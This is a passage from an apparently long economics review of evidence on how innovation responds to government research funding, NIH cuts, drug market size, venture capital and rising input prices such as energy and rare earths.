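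For nondefence research, a budget increase large enough to raise total government research capital by 1 percent eventually raises business productivity by about 0.2 percent. The stages follow each other slowly:

| What changes | When, after the budget increase |
|---|---|
| Government research spending | Little change for 18 months, peak after about 6 years |
| Number of researchers | Up by as much as 0.5 percent in years 3 to 8 |
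| Patents, weighted by market value | Up by as much as 2 percent, clearest in years 7 to 13 |
| New doctorates in science and engineering | Up after 7 or 8 years, by more than 1 percent at the peak around year 10 |
| Business productivity | Up by about 0.2 percent, clearest in years 8 to 15 |

Part of the 0.2 percent comes from roads, schools and universities that state and local governments build in the same years. After removing this part, Fieldhouse and Mertens put the elasticity of productivity at 0.11 for all government research capital and 0.06 for the nondefence half. Nondefence research capital averages 3.9 percent of national income, so increasing it by 1 percent costs about 0.04 percent of income and raises output by about 0.06 percent every year. That is a return of roughly 150 percent a year, within their range of 140 to 210 percent. An earlier draft of *The Returns to Government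 R&D* gave 150 to 300 percent.

An elasticity of 0.06 implies that a permanent 40 percent cut in nondefence research would leave productivity about 3 percent lower once the older research had lost its value. If productivity normally grows by 1 percent a year, this is a delay of roughly three years, which would take decades to build up in full. The cut would lower the level of productivity but not its long-run growth rate. This estimate assumes that the elasticity holds for cuts much deeper than most of those in the data.

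These results come from one country over about seventy years. The largest budget changes were at NASA, and excluding them makes the estimates much less certain but hardly changes their size. Clancy, in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth*, points to another possible bias. The launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik alarmed American politicians, but it also showed that space technology was ready to advance, so the research that followed may have been unusually productive. Clancy also describes a study by Arnaud Dyèvre (2024) that avoids some of these problems by linking firms to the government research closest to their patents. It found that 1 percent more government research raised firms' productivity by about 0.024 percent within five years.

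Fieldhouse and Mertens found no lasting gain in productivity from defence research within 15 years, whereas Moretti and colleagues did find gains. Secrecy may slow the spread of military technology, and more defence money goes to development than to basic research. Clancy suggests that Moretti and colleagues may have attributed some effects of civilian research to defence research, because the two budgets tend to rise together.

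### Why the first money buys less

Part of the delay is administrative. Congress votes the money, agencies invite and review proposals, and laboratories spend their grants over several years. Scientists then have to publish results, and companies have to find a use for them. Within ten years, only 20 percent of the NIH grants awarded in the early 1980s had produced a publication cited by a patent. For grants from the early 1990s, Azoulay and colleagues expected the share to reach almost 40 percent, either because science was reaching companies faster or because companies were patenting at an earlier stage. Drugs take much longer. Even twenty years after the award, fewer than 5 percent of grants were linked to a patent on an approved drug.

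In a field short of qualified researchers, much of a sudden budget increase at first goes to higher pay, as Goolsbee found. Laboratories can hire from neighbouring fields, but those fields then lose the people. The money can buy more research once it has paid to train additional doctoral students, but the first of them graduate five or more years later. A small, gradual increase strains the supply of researchers much less, so estimates based on small changes in funding probably overstate what a sudden doubling would achieve.

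Funders can run short of good projects as well as researchers. The NIH budget grew from $3.4 million in 1946 to $959 million in 1965. Sampat, in *Taking Stock*, recounts that government reviewers already doubted in 1955 whether there were enough worthwhile programmes to absorb the growth. Vannevar Bush, whose 1945 report had made the case for public funding of science, told Congress in 1963 that if funding grew large enough, it would inevitably pay for mediocre work.

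Funding cuts affect research faster than increases do, because a laboratory can dismiss staff within months but needs years to train their replacements. A brief cut can therefore harm research even after funding is restored, especially if the people who leave never return to the field.

### A 40 percent smaller NIH

In 2025 the Trump administration proposed cutting the NIH's budget by about 40 percent. Pierre Azoulay, Matt Clancy, Danielle Li and Bhaven Sampat responded with a study in *Science* of what a cut of this size would have meant in the past. Clancy's *What if the NIH had been 40% smaller?* summarises the method. The four economists used 27 years of review scores to reconstruct the order in which the NIH funded grants between 1980 and 2007. They assumed that every institute would have had 40 percent less money and would still have funded applications in order from the top of its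 list. The grants that would have gone unfunded are the "at-risk" grants.

They then examined the patents on 557 drugs that US regulators approved between 2000 and 2023. All were small-molecule drugs, compact compounds that patients often take as pills, with a new active ingredient. Good Science Project's *What if NIH Had Been 40% Smaller?* (2025) gives the counts:

| What at least one of the drug's patents does | Drugs | Share of 557 |
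|---|---|---|
| Acknowledges NIH funding | 40 | 7 percent |
| Acknowledges an at-risk grant | 14 | 3 percent |
| Cites an NIH-funded publication | 331 | 59 percent |
| Cites a publication from an at-risk grant | 286 | 51 percent |
| Draws at least a quarter of its citations from at-risk research | 65 | 12 percent |

The 286 drugs include Gleevec, which transformed the treatment of one form of leukaemia. But these links do not show that half of the new drugs would have been lost without the at-risk grants, because a company may cite a paper merely as background. A link to at least one at-risk grant is also likely by chance, since life-science patents in the 2019 study cited 14 publications on average. If at-risk grants produced 30 percent of NIH-funded papers and a drug's patents cited six NIH-funded papers at random, the chance that at least one came from an at-risk grant would be 88 percent.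 The actual share is 86 percent, or 286 of the 331 drugs whose patents cite NIH research.

Even where a paper was essential, the work might have happened without the at-risk grant. Another funder could have paid for it, the NIH could have made all its grants smaller instead of cancelling some, or another laboratory could have made the discovery later. In the last case patients would still have got the drug, but later, and counting citations cannot measure the delay. MIT News' *How federal research support has helped create life-changing medicines* reports that the researchers accept that a citation does not prove a drug depended on the cited work. They use the threshold of a quarter of citations to try to isolate stronger links. This is a sensible check, but the cut-off is arbitrary, since a drug can depend on a single paper out of forty.

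In other ways the study understates the damage. It leaves out vaccines, gene therapies and other biological drugs, as well as grants made after 2007. It also misses discoveries that led to a drug only through further research, and scientists who would never have had a career in a smaller research system.

The bottom 40 percent of grants probably produce less than 40 percent of the benefits, though still a substantial part. Azoulay and colleagues cite Li and Agha (2017), who found that better scores went with better results across all funded grants. But the 2019 study found that, among funded grants close to the cut-off, a better rank did not mean more publications or patents. Times Higher Education's *'Alternative history' shows half of drugs affected by smaller NIH* also reports that drugs linked to the at-risk grants were no less valuable than other drugs.

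The 2019 elasticity of 0.44 gives a more direct estimate, in which a 40 percent cut in funding reduces private patents in the affected areas by 20 percent, with a margin of error from about zero to 36 percent. The 20 percent figure lies between the 12 percent of drugs with strong links to at-risk research and the 51 percent with any link. The estimate is based on small changes in funding, so a cut deep enough to close laboratories could do more damage than it suggests.

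### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

Congress rejected the proposal. The article *John Edward Fogarty* (2026) reports that a law of 3 February 2026 gave the NIH $47.2 billion, $400 million more than the year before. In April the administration proposed a smaller cut, about 12 percent, for the following year.

The administration had meanwhile disrupted research without a change in the budget. According to ITIF's *How NIH-Funded Science Supports US Biopharmaceutical Innovation* (2025), the administration had reportedly terminated more than 2,100 NIH grants worth about $9.5 billion by May 2025. The Brennan Center counts over $3 billion in NIH and National Science Foundation grants that the administration cut or froze that year. Courts later reversed some or most of the NIH terminations, but an interrupted clinical trial may be impossible to repair. *Implications of year 1 Trump Administration policies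 for Americans' lung health* reports that the cuts disrupted more than 380 trials.

These are effects on research, and any effect on new drugs is still years away. In an interview for Fierce Biotech's *'Alternative history' of the NIH* (2025), Azoulay said he expects the consequences of current cuts to begin in about 15 years.

Earlier cuts suggest that some effects may appear sooner. In *Cutting the Innovation Engine*, Babina, He and colleagues studied researchers at 22 US universities whose narrow fields had large, temporary cuts in federal funding. The researchers published less, especially basic and highly cited work, and their chance of founding a high-technology company fell by nearly half. Yet their chance of being named as an inventor on a patent doubled, because some had turned to companies for money, and companies are more likely than federal funders to claim ownership of the results.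 A rise in university patents over the next few years would therefore be poor evidence that the 2025 cuts did no harm.

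## How strongly does innovation follow expected sales and investors' money?

Grants and tax credits lower what companies pay for research. Expected earnings from the results matter too, and governments change these when they set drug prices, lengthen patents or extend health insurance. The best evidence comes from medicines, because regulators date and classify every new drug, and population figures show years ahead how many people are likely to need it.

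### Why a larger market attracts research

Developing a drug costs about the same whether a thousand people need it or ten million. Suppose that each project costs a company $100 million and that a successful drug earns $1 billion after production costs. The company should start every project with more than a 10 percent chance of success. If the market doubles and those earnings double with it, the threshold falls to 5 percent. A larger market brings more drugs, but the extra projects are less likely to succeed, so the number of drugs may grow by less than the market does.

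Competition also weakens the response. Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues (2014), in *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation*, set out a simple model in which the number of drugs for a disease is

N = √(m × t / 2K)

where m is the number of potential patients, K the cost of developing a drug, and t a measure of how much patients care about the differences between drugs. Doubling the number of patients raises the number of drugs by only 41 percent, because rival drugs push prices down. Total revenue also rises by 41 percent, so the elasticity of new drugs with respect to revenue is exactly 1. It falls below 1 if development costs rise as the market grows, for instance because companies have already found the easy treatments.

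A good new drug creates sales of its own, so comparing sales with the number of new drugs would be misleading. Researchers therefore look for changes in the market that invention did not cause.

### Ageing and new drugs in the United States

Between 1970 and 2000, American baby boomers moved from youth into middle age. Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, used this shift to study 33 categories of drugs. They took each age group's spending on each category from surveys of the late 1990s and held that pattern fixed, so their measure of the "potential market" changed only with the number and incomes of people of each age. They then compared this measure with the number of drugs US regulators approved in each five-year period.

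People usually quote the result that a 1 percent larger market leads to 4 to 6 percent more new drugs. In Acemoglu and Linn's 2003 working paper, that range included generics, which are copies of existing drugs. Their January 2004 draft gave about 5 percent for non-generic drugs, and their published paper estimates 3.8 percent, with a margin of error from about 1.6 to 6.1. For drugs with a new active ingredient, the closest measure of real innovation, the published estimate is 3.5 percent, or 5.8 percent using the size of the market five years later. These estimates depend partly on antibiotics. Without them, the figure for non-generic drugs falls to 1.7 percent, and neither that figure nor the one for drugs with a new active ingredient is statistically significant.

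An elasticity of 4 is hard to reconcile with theory, but it is measured against the potential market rather than actual sales. Using a survey of doctors, Acemoglu and Linn found that actual drug use rose by about 4 percent for every 1 percent rise in the potential market. Dividing the elasticity of 4 by this figure gives an elasticity of about 1 with respect to the actual market. This correction is rough. The estimate for drug use has a wide margin of error, and Acemoglu and Linn note that use may have grown partly because the growing categories got more and better drugs. In that case, innovation caused some of the market's growth, and dividing by all of that growth makes the elasticity too small.

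### Worldwide sales and the $2.5 billion drug

Dubois and colleagues used sales data from 1997 to 2007 for 630 patented active ingredients in 14 countries. They estimated each drug's revenue over about twenty years, giving less weight to later income, and added up these estimates by type of drug and four-year period. To isolate changes in demand, they used only the part of revenue they could predict from population, deaths from the relevant diseases and national income.

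Dubois and colleagues found an elasticity of 0.23, averaged across separate estimates for different types of drugs. The abstract of the published article, *Market size and pharmaceutical innovation* (2015), gives the same figure. When they assumed a single elasticity for all types, their preferred estimate was 0.10, and estimates ranged from 0.03 to 0.32 depending on the method.

The same calculation gives the well-known figure of $2.5 billion in extra revenue per new drug, which is the average lifetime revenue per drug divided by the elasticity. The average must therefore be near $600 million. With an elasticity of 0.10, the figure would be well over $5 billion. The $2.5 billion is the present value of about $203 million a year for twenty years. Dubois and colleagues consider this figure plausible because development costs about $800 million to $1 billion, and production and marketing take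 up roughly half of revenue.

| | Acemoglu and Linn | Dubois and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Market | United States | 14 countries |
| Measure of market size | Potential spending, based on age and income | Expected lifetime revenue |
| Measure of innovation | Approvals of non-generic drugs and of new active ingredients | New active ingredients launched in any of the countries |
| Elasticity | 3.8 and 3.5, or about 1 for the actual market | 0.23 |

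The difference between potential and actual markets explains most of the gap, and geography explains some of the rest. *The Elasticity of Pharmaceutical Innovation* (Filson, Van Nuys and colleagues, 2025) points out that profit margins are much higher in the United States, which accounted for about 40 percent of the revenue that Dubois and colleagues studied. If sales elsewhere had no effect on innovation, an overall elasticity of 0.23 would mean a US elasticity of 0.58. Missing data may also have lowered the estimate, because Dubois and colleagues observed at most 11 years of sales for each drug and filled in the other years from the average pattern for its type.

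Both studies mainly measure the direction of research. They remove changes that affect all types of drugs equally, then test whether the types whose markets grew fastest also got the most additional drugs. Suppose the number of pharmaceutical scientists is fixed, the market for heart drugs grows by 10 percent and the market for skin drugs shrinks. Scientists may move from skin to heart research until the numbers of new drugs match the new market sizes. The elasticity would then be about 1, even though total research had not changed. A policy that reduces revenue from all drugs gives scientists no reason to switch fields in this way.

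Acemoglu and Linn acknowledge this in a footnote. When they stop removing the common changes, the elasticity with respect to the potential market falls to 0.22 for non-generic drugs and 0.41 for new active ingredients. These figures also reflect everything else that changed over thirty years, such as the cost of clinical trials, so they are poor estimates of the effect on total innovation, but they suggest that it is much smaller than 4.

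### Vaccines

Three changes in US policy made some vaccines much more profitable. In 1986 the government set up a fund that protected makers of several childhood vaccines from lawsuits. In 1991 it recommended hepatitis B vaccination for all infants. In 1993 Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, began to pay the full cost of flu vaccination. Finkelstein's *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy* (2004) compared vaccines against the six affected diseases with vaccines against 26 others.

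Companies started about 1.2 additional clinical trials a year for each affected disease, compared with about 0.5 a year before the policies. The hepatitis B policy raised expected revenue by $518 million a year, and the flu policy raised it by $98 million. A trial costs about $16 million, including later stages of testing. From these figures, Finkelstein calculates that each extra dollar of yearly revenue led to 6 cents of extra research spending a year. After seven years, regulators were approving 0.3 to 0.4 more vaccines a year for each affected disease.

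This is hard to convert into an elasticity. Dubois and colleagues report one of 2.75, but the market for infant hepatitis B vaccination started from almost nothing, so its percentage increase was close to infinite. Filson and colleagues therefore doubt that an elasticity means much in this case. The 6 cents per dollar is easier to interpret.

Unlike the studies of ageing, this one offers some evidence about the total amount of research. If companies had just moved money between vaccines, trials for the unaffected diseases should have fallen, but they kept rising. Finkelstein found no clear increase in animal testing or patents, but her data on both were weaker. Companies seem to have responded mostly by testing ideas they already had. More than half of the extra trials were for combination vaccines, which usually require less new science than a vaccine against a single disease.

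### Forecasting the effect of lower drug prices

Estimates of these elasticities have become part of a political dispute. The US Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 lets Medicare negotiate the prices of some drugs, with the first negotiated prices taking effect in 2026. Lower prices help patients and taxpayers now but may mean fewer new drugs later.

Filson and colleagues reviewed the evidence and concluded that the long-run elasticity of new drugs with respect to US revenue is usually between 0.25 and 1.5. Estimates based on Medicare's drug coverage, which Congress passed in 2003, are higher, but Filson and colleagues do not treat them as long-run effects. Blume-Kohout and Sood (2013) found that in the fields that gained most from the coverage, the number of drugs entering human trials rose by 26 percent within two years and by 51 percent by 2008 to 2010. The implied elasticity for new drug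 launches was 2.8. But the first new drugs compete with later ones, which makes further research less profitable. In Filson's 2012 model, abolishing price controls worldwide almost triples the number of research programmes at first, but the increase later shrinks to 50 percent.

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the effects of bills for the US Congress, modeled a scenario in which the industry's expected profits fall by 18 percent. By the third decade, companies launch 8 percent fewer drugs a year, an elasticity of about 0.45. The table applies other elasticities to the same 18 percent cut. It assumes that revenue and profits fall by the same percentage and that companies would otherwise launch 500 drugs a decade.

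| Elasticity | Basis | Drugs lost per decade |
|---|---|---|
| 0.23 | Dubois and colleagues | About 20 |
| 0.45 | CBO model | About 40 |
| 1 | Filson's 2012 model | About 90 |
| 1.5 | Top of the range in Filson and colleagues | About 130 |
| 4 | Acemoglu and Linn, misapplied to actual revenue | About 270 |

The last row is an easy mistake to make. Marginal Revolution's *Price Regulation of Pharmaceuticals* (2004) applied the elasticity of 4 to the question of how much a 10 percent price cut would reduce drug research. But potential and actual markets differ, and patients also buy more when the price is lower. Filson and colleagues use estimates implying that a 10 percent price cut reduces revenue by about 7 percent. On the other side of the dispute, FREOPP's *Price Hikes by Large Drug Companies Fail to Drive Medical Innovation* relies on the elasticity of 0.23, the lowest in the table.

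Filson and colleagues argue that the CBO's elasticity is too low. In the CBO's model, lower prices affect clinical trials but not the earlier search for new compounds. The model also applies the cut only to drugs that companies expect to be in the most profitable fifth, although the chance of an unexpected success helps pay for many other projects. The second objection is strong, but the first is harder to judge because Finkelstein found no clear response in early research on vaccines. For a policy that lowers revenue across the whole industry, the lower half of the range from 0.25 to 1.5 seems more likely, since several of the high estimates include research that moved between diseases. The elasticity could be higher for very deep cuts. In a simulation by Abbott and Vernon (2007), the elasticity with respect to revenue is about 0.6 for price cuts of 10 to 25 percent and 1.4 for cuts of 40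 to 50 percent.

Forecasts also depend on how much revenue a policy removes. Medicare's negotiated prices can take effect about nine years after approval for small-molecule drugs and thirteen years for biological ones. Without negotiation, a drug might earn the same amount every year for thirteen years and then lose its sales to generics. If negotiation halved its revenue from the tenth year, its value at launch would fall by about 12 percent at an interest rate of 5 percent, or 9 percent at 10 percent. The loss would be smaller if Medicare bought only part of the output, and larger if sales grew over time.

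The difference between nine and thirteen years may also change which drugs companies develop. Vital Transformation (2025), a consultancy, quotes a biotechnology executive who says he will not fund small-molecule drugs because nine years is too short. His complaint is weak evidence of fewer drugs overall, since the same money could go into biological drugs. Better evidence that companies change direction comes from what happened after private insurers began refusing to cover particular drugs to get lower prices. Companies then invested less in diseases that already had competing treatments, according to a 2022 study by Agha, Kim and Li, which the economist Craig Garthwaite describes in a passage reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Supply is elastic, installment #6437* (2025). Patients lose less from this than they would from losing the first drug for a condition, because they already have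 similar drugs.

A price cut does not always reduce revenue. China's national insurance scheme demands large discounts on drugs but then covers them, which brings in many more patients. *Expected Insurance Coverage and Pharmaceutical Innovation* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compared drugs with vaccines, which the scheme did not affect, and found that the scheme increased clinical trials by 0.56 per disease per year. Governments can also increase drug companies' revenue by delaying competition. A US law roughly doubled the time makers of certain antibiotics could sell them without generic competitors, and *Policy Incentives for Pharmaceutical Innovation* (Kong and Zhao, 2025) found that companies increased their work at several stages of development.

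### Venture capital and patents

A company with no products cannot pay for research out of sales, so many young technology companies rely on venture capital, money from funds that buy shares in risky new firms. Because investors look for companies with good ideas, patents and venture capital would tend to appear together even if the money had no effect. Robert Litan of the Kauffman Foundation, which studies entrepreneurship, made this point in Bloomberg BusinessWeek's *Does Venture Capital Spur Innovation?*, noting that innovators approach investors rather than the reverse.

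Kortum and Lerner (2000), in *Assessing the Contribution of Venture Capital to Innovation*, tried to separate the two effects by studying twenty US industries over three decades. In 1979 the US government made it easier for pension funds to invest in venture capital, and venture fundraising grew rapidly for reasons unrelated to any particular invention. Industries that received more venture capital then patented significantly more. From 1983 to 1992, venture capital equalled less than 3 percent of company research spending but may have accounted for 8 percent of industrial innovations. By that estimate, a dollar of venture capital produced about three times as many patents as a dollar of ordinary company research.

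That ratio is lower than some earlier estimates. A working paper by Kortum and Lerner had put venture capital's share of innovations at 15 percent, and BusinessWeek reported that venture capital could be up to ten times as effective. Even a factor of three may be too high as a measure of invention, because start-ups have a special reason to patent, which is to show investors that they own something valuable. The ratio is also an average, and additional money may have less effect. Doubling the supply of venture capital would mean funding companies that investors now reject, and some of the engineers they hired would come from other firms. Because the study measures patenting within an industry, it can't establish how much of the increase was new to the economy as a whole.

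### When funding booms or dries up

Venture funding rises and falls much more sharply than company research budgets. In *How Resilient is Venture-Backed Innovation?* (2020), Sabrina Howell, Josh Lerner and two co-authors examined four decades of US patents and found that investment in the youngest companies falls especially steeply in recessions. The patents venture-backed companies apply for during recessions get fewer citations, are less original and have weaker links to basic science. Investors seem to prefer safer projects when money is scarce, so counting patents would understate the damage to innovation.

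Booms have the opposite effect. Ramana Nanda and Matthew Rhodes-Kropf (2013) found that start-ups first funded when investors were most active were more likely to fail. But those that went public were valued more highly when they did, and had more patents and citations, than successful companies first funded in quieter periods. Plentiful money therefore pays for more failures and for some unusually good ideas that cautious investors would have turned down. Both studies are mainly about the kind of innovation investors fund, and neither estimates how much total innovation falls when venture capital halves.

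The effect of a funding cut also depends on its cause. In a recession, investors become cautious about almost everything, whereas a rule aimed at one industry, such as a privacy law, may lead them to move their money to another industry or country. As with public grants, even a short interruption can do lasting harm, because a start-up that runs out of cash may close before funding recovers.

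## Do dearer inputs slow innovation or redirect it?

Taxes, embargoes and shortages can raise the price of a firm's inputs, such as fuel, labour or metals. Higher costs shrink the firm's sales and leave it less money for research, but they also raise the reward for inventions that use less of the expensive input. In *The Theory of Wages* (1932), the British economist John Hicks described a change in relative input prices as "itself a spur to invention, and to invention of a particular kind". Economists call this effect induced innovation.

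### Why save one cost and not another?

A rise in the price of fuel gives a firm more reason to look for ways to save fuel. A dollar saved on fuel is still worth the same as a dollar saved on wages, but a fuel-saving invention now saves more dollars. Suppose a haulage company spends $10 million a year on fuel and $90 million on everything else. An invention that lets it do the same work with 10 percent less fuel saves $1 million a year. If the price of fuel doubles and the company's fuel use is otherwise unchanged, the same invention saves $2 million. An invention that cuts its other costs by 10 percent saves $9 million either way. The company may still do most of its research on those other costs, but some fuel-saving projects that used to lose money become profitable.

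In practice the company will use less fuel, so the invention will have less fuel to save. In Daron Acemoglu's 2002 theory of the direction of technical change, a price effect favours inventions for the scarce input, while a market-size effect favours inventions for inputs that firms use in large amounts. Which effect is stronger depends on the elasticity of substitution. At an elasticity of 0.5, a doubled price lowers fuel use relative to other inputs by 29 percent. If other spending stays at $90 million, fuel spending rises to $14.1 million and the invention saves $1.41 million. At 1, the two effects cancel and the invention saves $1 million, as before. At 2, fuel use falls by 75 percent and the invention saves only $0.5 million. A company that can replace fuel so easily has less reason to save it and more reason to improve the replacement, such as electric lorries.

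The total amount of research also depends on how well the company does. If more expensive fuel loses it customers and its other spending drops to $80 million, then at an elasticity of 0.5 the fuel-saving invention is worth $1.26 million and the other invention $8 million, for a total of $9.26 million, down from $10 million. The company then has more reason to work on saving fuel but less reason to do research overall.

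### When scarcity speeds up invention

Some economic historians argue that scarcity can also raise the total amount of innovation. H. J. Habakkuk held that technology advanced faster in the United States than in Britain in the nineteenth century because American labour was scarce, and Robert Allen sees high British wages as the main cause of the Industrial Revolution. Acemoglu (2010), in *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?*, showed that scarce labour speeds up technological progress if new technology makes an additional worker less valuable, as a welding robot does. It slows progress if new technology makes an additional worker more valuable, as a better welding torch does. Most standard models of growth assume the second kind of technology, so in them scarcity slows progress.

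For inventions that make an input go further, such as fuel-saving engines, the result depends on the elasticity of substitution. In the common case where doubling all inputs doubles output, Acemoglu's condition simplifies, and scarcity of an input encourages these inventions if

the input's share of total costs < 1 − the elasticity of substitution

With an elasticity of 0.5, scarcity of an input encourages inventions that save it only if the input accounts for less than half of costs. With an elasticity of 0.8, the input must account for less than a fifth. At 1 or above, scarcity always discourages these inventions. A shortage of an input with a small share of costs does little to reduce total output, so inventions that save it still have a large market.

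Acemoglu also gives a numerical example in which machines can take over workers' tasks. A minimum wage 25 percent above the market wage raises the level of automation from 0.75 to 0.80, on a scale from 0 to 1. Employment falls by 49 percent, compared with 28 percent if technology had stayed the same. Induced invention helps firms do without the expensive input, so they cut their use of it further.

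More invention does not always mean more output. If firms already use the technology that suits them best, and their inventions benefit nobody else, a price rise can only push them towards a technology they had rejected. The price rise can increase output if inventors receive only part of the benefit of their work and therefore invent too little. Acemoglu applies this reasoning to the Porter hypothesis, the claim that stricter environmental rules make industry more productive. In the model, the claim holds for a small pollution tax where there was none before. A high tax can push firms into cleaner technology that reduces output, although the public may still gain from less pollution.

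### Energy prices, appliances and cars

Energy is the best-studied input because its price has swung widely, often for political reasons. For *The Induced Innovation Hypothesis and Energy-Saving Technological Change* (1999), Newell, Jaffe and Stavins collected data on 1,425 models of air conditioners and gas water heaters, mostly from Sears catalogues published between 1958 and 1993. They estimated how the cost of making a model depended on its capacity and energy use, and how this relationship changed over time. This let them separate general progress, which makes all models cheaper, from progress that specifically makes efficient models cheaper. They assumed that manufacturers respond to energy prices after three years, about the time it takes to redesign a product line.

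Energy prices had no measurable effect on the overall pace of progress. In two of the three estimates, progress was faster when energy was expensive, but none of the three is statistically significant. Prices did affect the direction of progress in air conditioners. In 1975, a room air conditioner that used 10 percent less electricity cost about 4 percent more to make, and a 10 percent rise in electricity prices later reduced this extra cost by about a tenth. The result for central air conditioners was similar but less certain.

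Innovation in water heaters did not respond to energy prices, even though gas prices rose by about 85 percent between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s, compared with only 35 percent for electricity. Perhaps engineers had few good options left, since cutting a water heater's energy use by 10 percent raised its cost by 40 percent.

Across all three products, Newell and colleagues associate a quarter to a half of the gain in average efficiency over two decades with the rise in energy prices after 1973. Part of this gain came from manufacturers offering more of the efficient models they already knew how to make. Much of the remaining improvement would have happened without higher energy prices.

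Popp (2002), in *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, similarly found that higher energy prices led to more US patents for energy-saving inventions between 1970 and 1994. The quality of existing knowledge, which Popp measured from patent citations, also had a strong effect. A price rise may therefore prompt few inventions in a field where earlier research offers few useful ideas.

According to *The effect of new technology on energy consumption* (2001), which covers 13 industries, about two-thirds of the response of energy use to energy prices comes from firms replacing energy with other inputs, and one-third from induced invention. Both substitution and invention take time. In Casey's (2017) model, firms choose a machine's energy needs when they build it and can hardly change them afterwards, so they have little scope to replace energy at first and more as they replace their machines.

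Cars are a case where a rival technology can replace the one that uses the expensive input. *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency and Directed Technical Change* (Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, 2012) used patent records from 80 countries, counting only inventions for which firms had sought protection in the United States, Europe and Japan. Between 1978 and 2005 these included about 6,400 "clean" patents, on electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles, and 18,700 "dirty" ones, on combustion engines. The study compares firms that depend on different national markets, so a Japanese fuel tax, for example, matters more to Toyota than to General Motors. It measures this dependence by where each firm had patented before 1986.

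A 10 percent rise in fuel prices led firms to file about 10 percent more clean patents and 6 percent fewer dirty ones in the following year. Some of the dirty patents were for engines that use less fuel. In a separate estimate, the same price rise was associated with about 3 percent more of these patents, an effect too small to distinguish from zero, and 8 percent fewer patents for all other engines. This fits the theory, because expensive fuel makes a fuel-saving engine more valuable to each driver but reduces the number of drivers who want a combustion engine.

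The direction of these effects is more certain than their size. Another common statistical method gives an elasticity of −2.5 for dirty patents, which Aghion and colleagues consider unreasonably large. The same method shows no significant effect on clean patents.

The study also found path dependence, meaning that firms tend to keep inventing in fields where they have invented before. A firm with 10 percent more past clean patents filed about 3 percent more new ones, and one with 10 percent more past engine patents filed nearly 6 percent more new ones. Firms also tended to invent in the same fields as other inventors in the countries where they did their research. So an industry with a long history in one technology is slow to switch to another, but even a temporary price rise can have lasting effects on what it invents.

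### When supply is cut off

An embargo can raise prices far more than a tax. During the American Civil War, a blockade of southern ports cut Britain off from its main source of cotton. Aghion and colleagues cite Walker Hanlon's finding that the resulting price changes led British inventors to improve machines for Indian cotton. Because mills could substitute Indian cotton for American, invention moved towards the kind they could still buy. Many Lancashire mills still closed for lack of cotton, and the region suffered severe hardship.

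Rare earths are much harder to replace. They are a group of 17 metals that manufacturers use, often in tiny quantities, in magnets, catalysts and batteries. In 2009 China mined 98 percent of the world's supply. In July 2010 it cut its export quota for the second half of the year by 72 percent, and restrictions tightened further after a dispute with Japan. Prices of individual metals rose to between 10 and 45 times their previous level. They then declined but stayed high for about five years, until China lifted its quotas after losing a case at the World Trade Organization.

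Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues (2025) used a difference-in-differences design to study the effects of China's rare earth export restrictions in *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains*. They measured each industry's exposure by how much of each metal it used and how hard experts considered that metal to replace. They used a language model to find patents on ways to use rare earths more efficiently or do without them. Outside China, an industry one standard deviation more exposed than average had 7.4 percent more of these patents after the restrictions began. Within China, where the metals remained available, exposure made no clear difference.

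In one of the patents, the South Korean company Daesung Electric redesigned a position sensor to work without a rare-earth magnet and gave the price increase as its reason. The surge in patents faded after China lifted the quotas.

Outside China, exports also grew faster in more exposed industries, by 0.35 percentage points a year for each standard deviation of exposure. This comparison leaves out any harm that all industries shared, so it does not show that the shortage helped the more exposed ones in absolute terms.

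Alfaro and colleagues estimated the overall effect with a model of world trade in which a Chinese export tax triples the price of rare earths for foreign buyers. If technology stays the same, national income outside China falls by 0.04 to 0.08 percent. If firms can redirect their research, it falls by only 0.01 to 0.03 percent. In the model, redirecting research removes about two-thirds of the loss.

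The model uses elasticities of substitution that range from 0.77 in transport equipment to 1.39 in textiles. The researchers inferred these from how patenting changed with prices by assuming the theory is correct, so the elasticities can't be used to test it. The patent results are better evidence, because the experts based their judgments of how replaceable each metal was on the technology of 2008, before the shortage.

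A blockade can also spread technology that already exists elsewhere. Réka Juhász (2018), whom Alfaro and colleagues cite, found that mechanised cotton spinning grew more in French regions where the blockade of British trade during the Napoleonic Wars had a stronger effect. British spinners already used such machines, and the blockade protected French spinners from British competition, so the case is better evidence about protecting a young industry than about how expensive inputs affect invention.

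### New invention or displaced invention?

A rough calculation from the estimates for cars suggests that a 10 percent rise in fuel prices cuts the total number of patents by nearly 2 percent. Of every 30 patents in the data, about 22 were on combustion engines and 8 on clean vehicles. The price rise adds about 0.8 clean patents and removes about 1.3 combustion-engine patents. By 2005 firms were filing 60 clean patents for every 100 combustion-engine patents, and at that ratio the gain and the loss cancel. Fuel prices seem to have changed what carmakers invented much more than how much they invented, which matches the result for air conditioners.

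There is less sign of displacement between industries. *Environmental Policy in the Presence of Induced Technological Change* (2016) cites David Popp and Richard Newell, who found no evidence that more energy research came at the expense of research elsewhere. In electricity, *Induced Innovation, Inventors, and the Energy Transition* (Dugoua and Gerarden, 2023) found that very few inventors patent in both clean and dirty technologies. It estimates that clean patenting would rise by about a third in the medium run if the price of natural gas rose by enough to cover the damage from its carbon emissions. Because inventors are so specialised, much of that rise probably would not come from people leaving fossil-fuel research. But anyone drawn into clean energy research by the higher gas price might otherwise have invented something in another field.

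The rare earth results show that research shifted towards rare earths, but not whether total research grew, because they adjust for the total number of patents in each industry. In the trade model, research moves between industries and total research investment falls slightly. To match the size of the shift in the patent data, Alfaro and colleagues had to assume that inventors working on the same input reduce one another's productivity, an effect they suggest may reflect a limited supply of research resources.

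Higher input prices probably displace more research across the whole economy than these studies can detect. Goolsbee's findings on scientists' pay suggest that the supply of researchers grows slowly, so in the short run most of the researchers working on saving an input must come from other projects. A study of one sector will miss the loss if those projects were spread over many other sectors. The displaced work had some value, since firms preferred it before the price rose, but the country loses little if the new research has larger spillovers than the work it displaced.

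Estimates of how much induced invention reduces the cost of climate policy vary accordingly. *Environmental Policy in the Presence of Induced Technological Change* puts the saving at 12 percent for a 10 percent cut in emissions, but its model leaves out displacement. Two of the earlier models it reviews put the saving at 30 percent and at half the cost.

### Inputs with and without good substitutes

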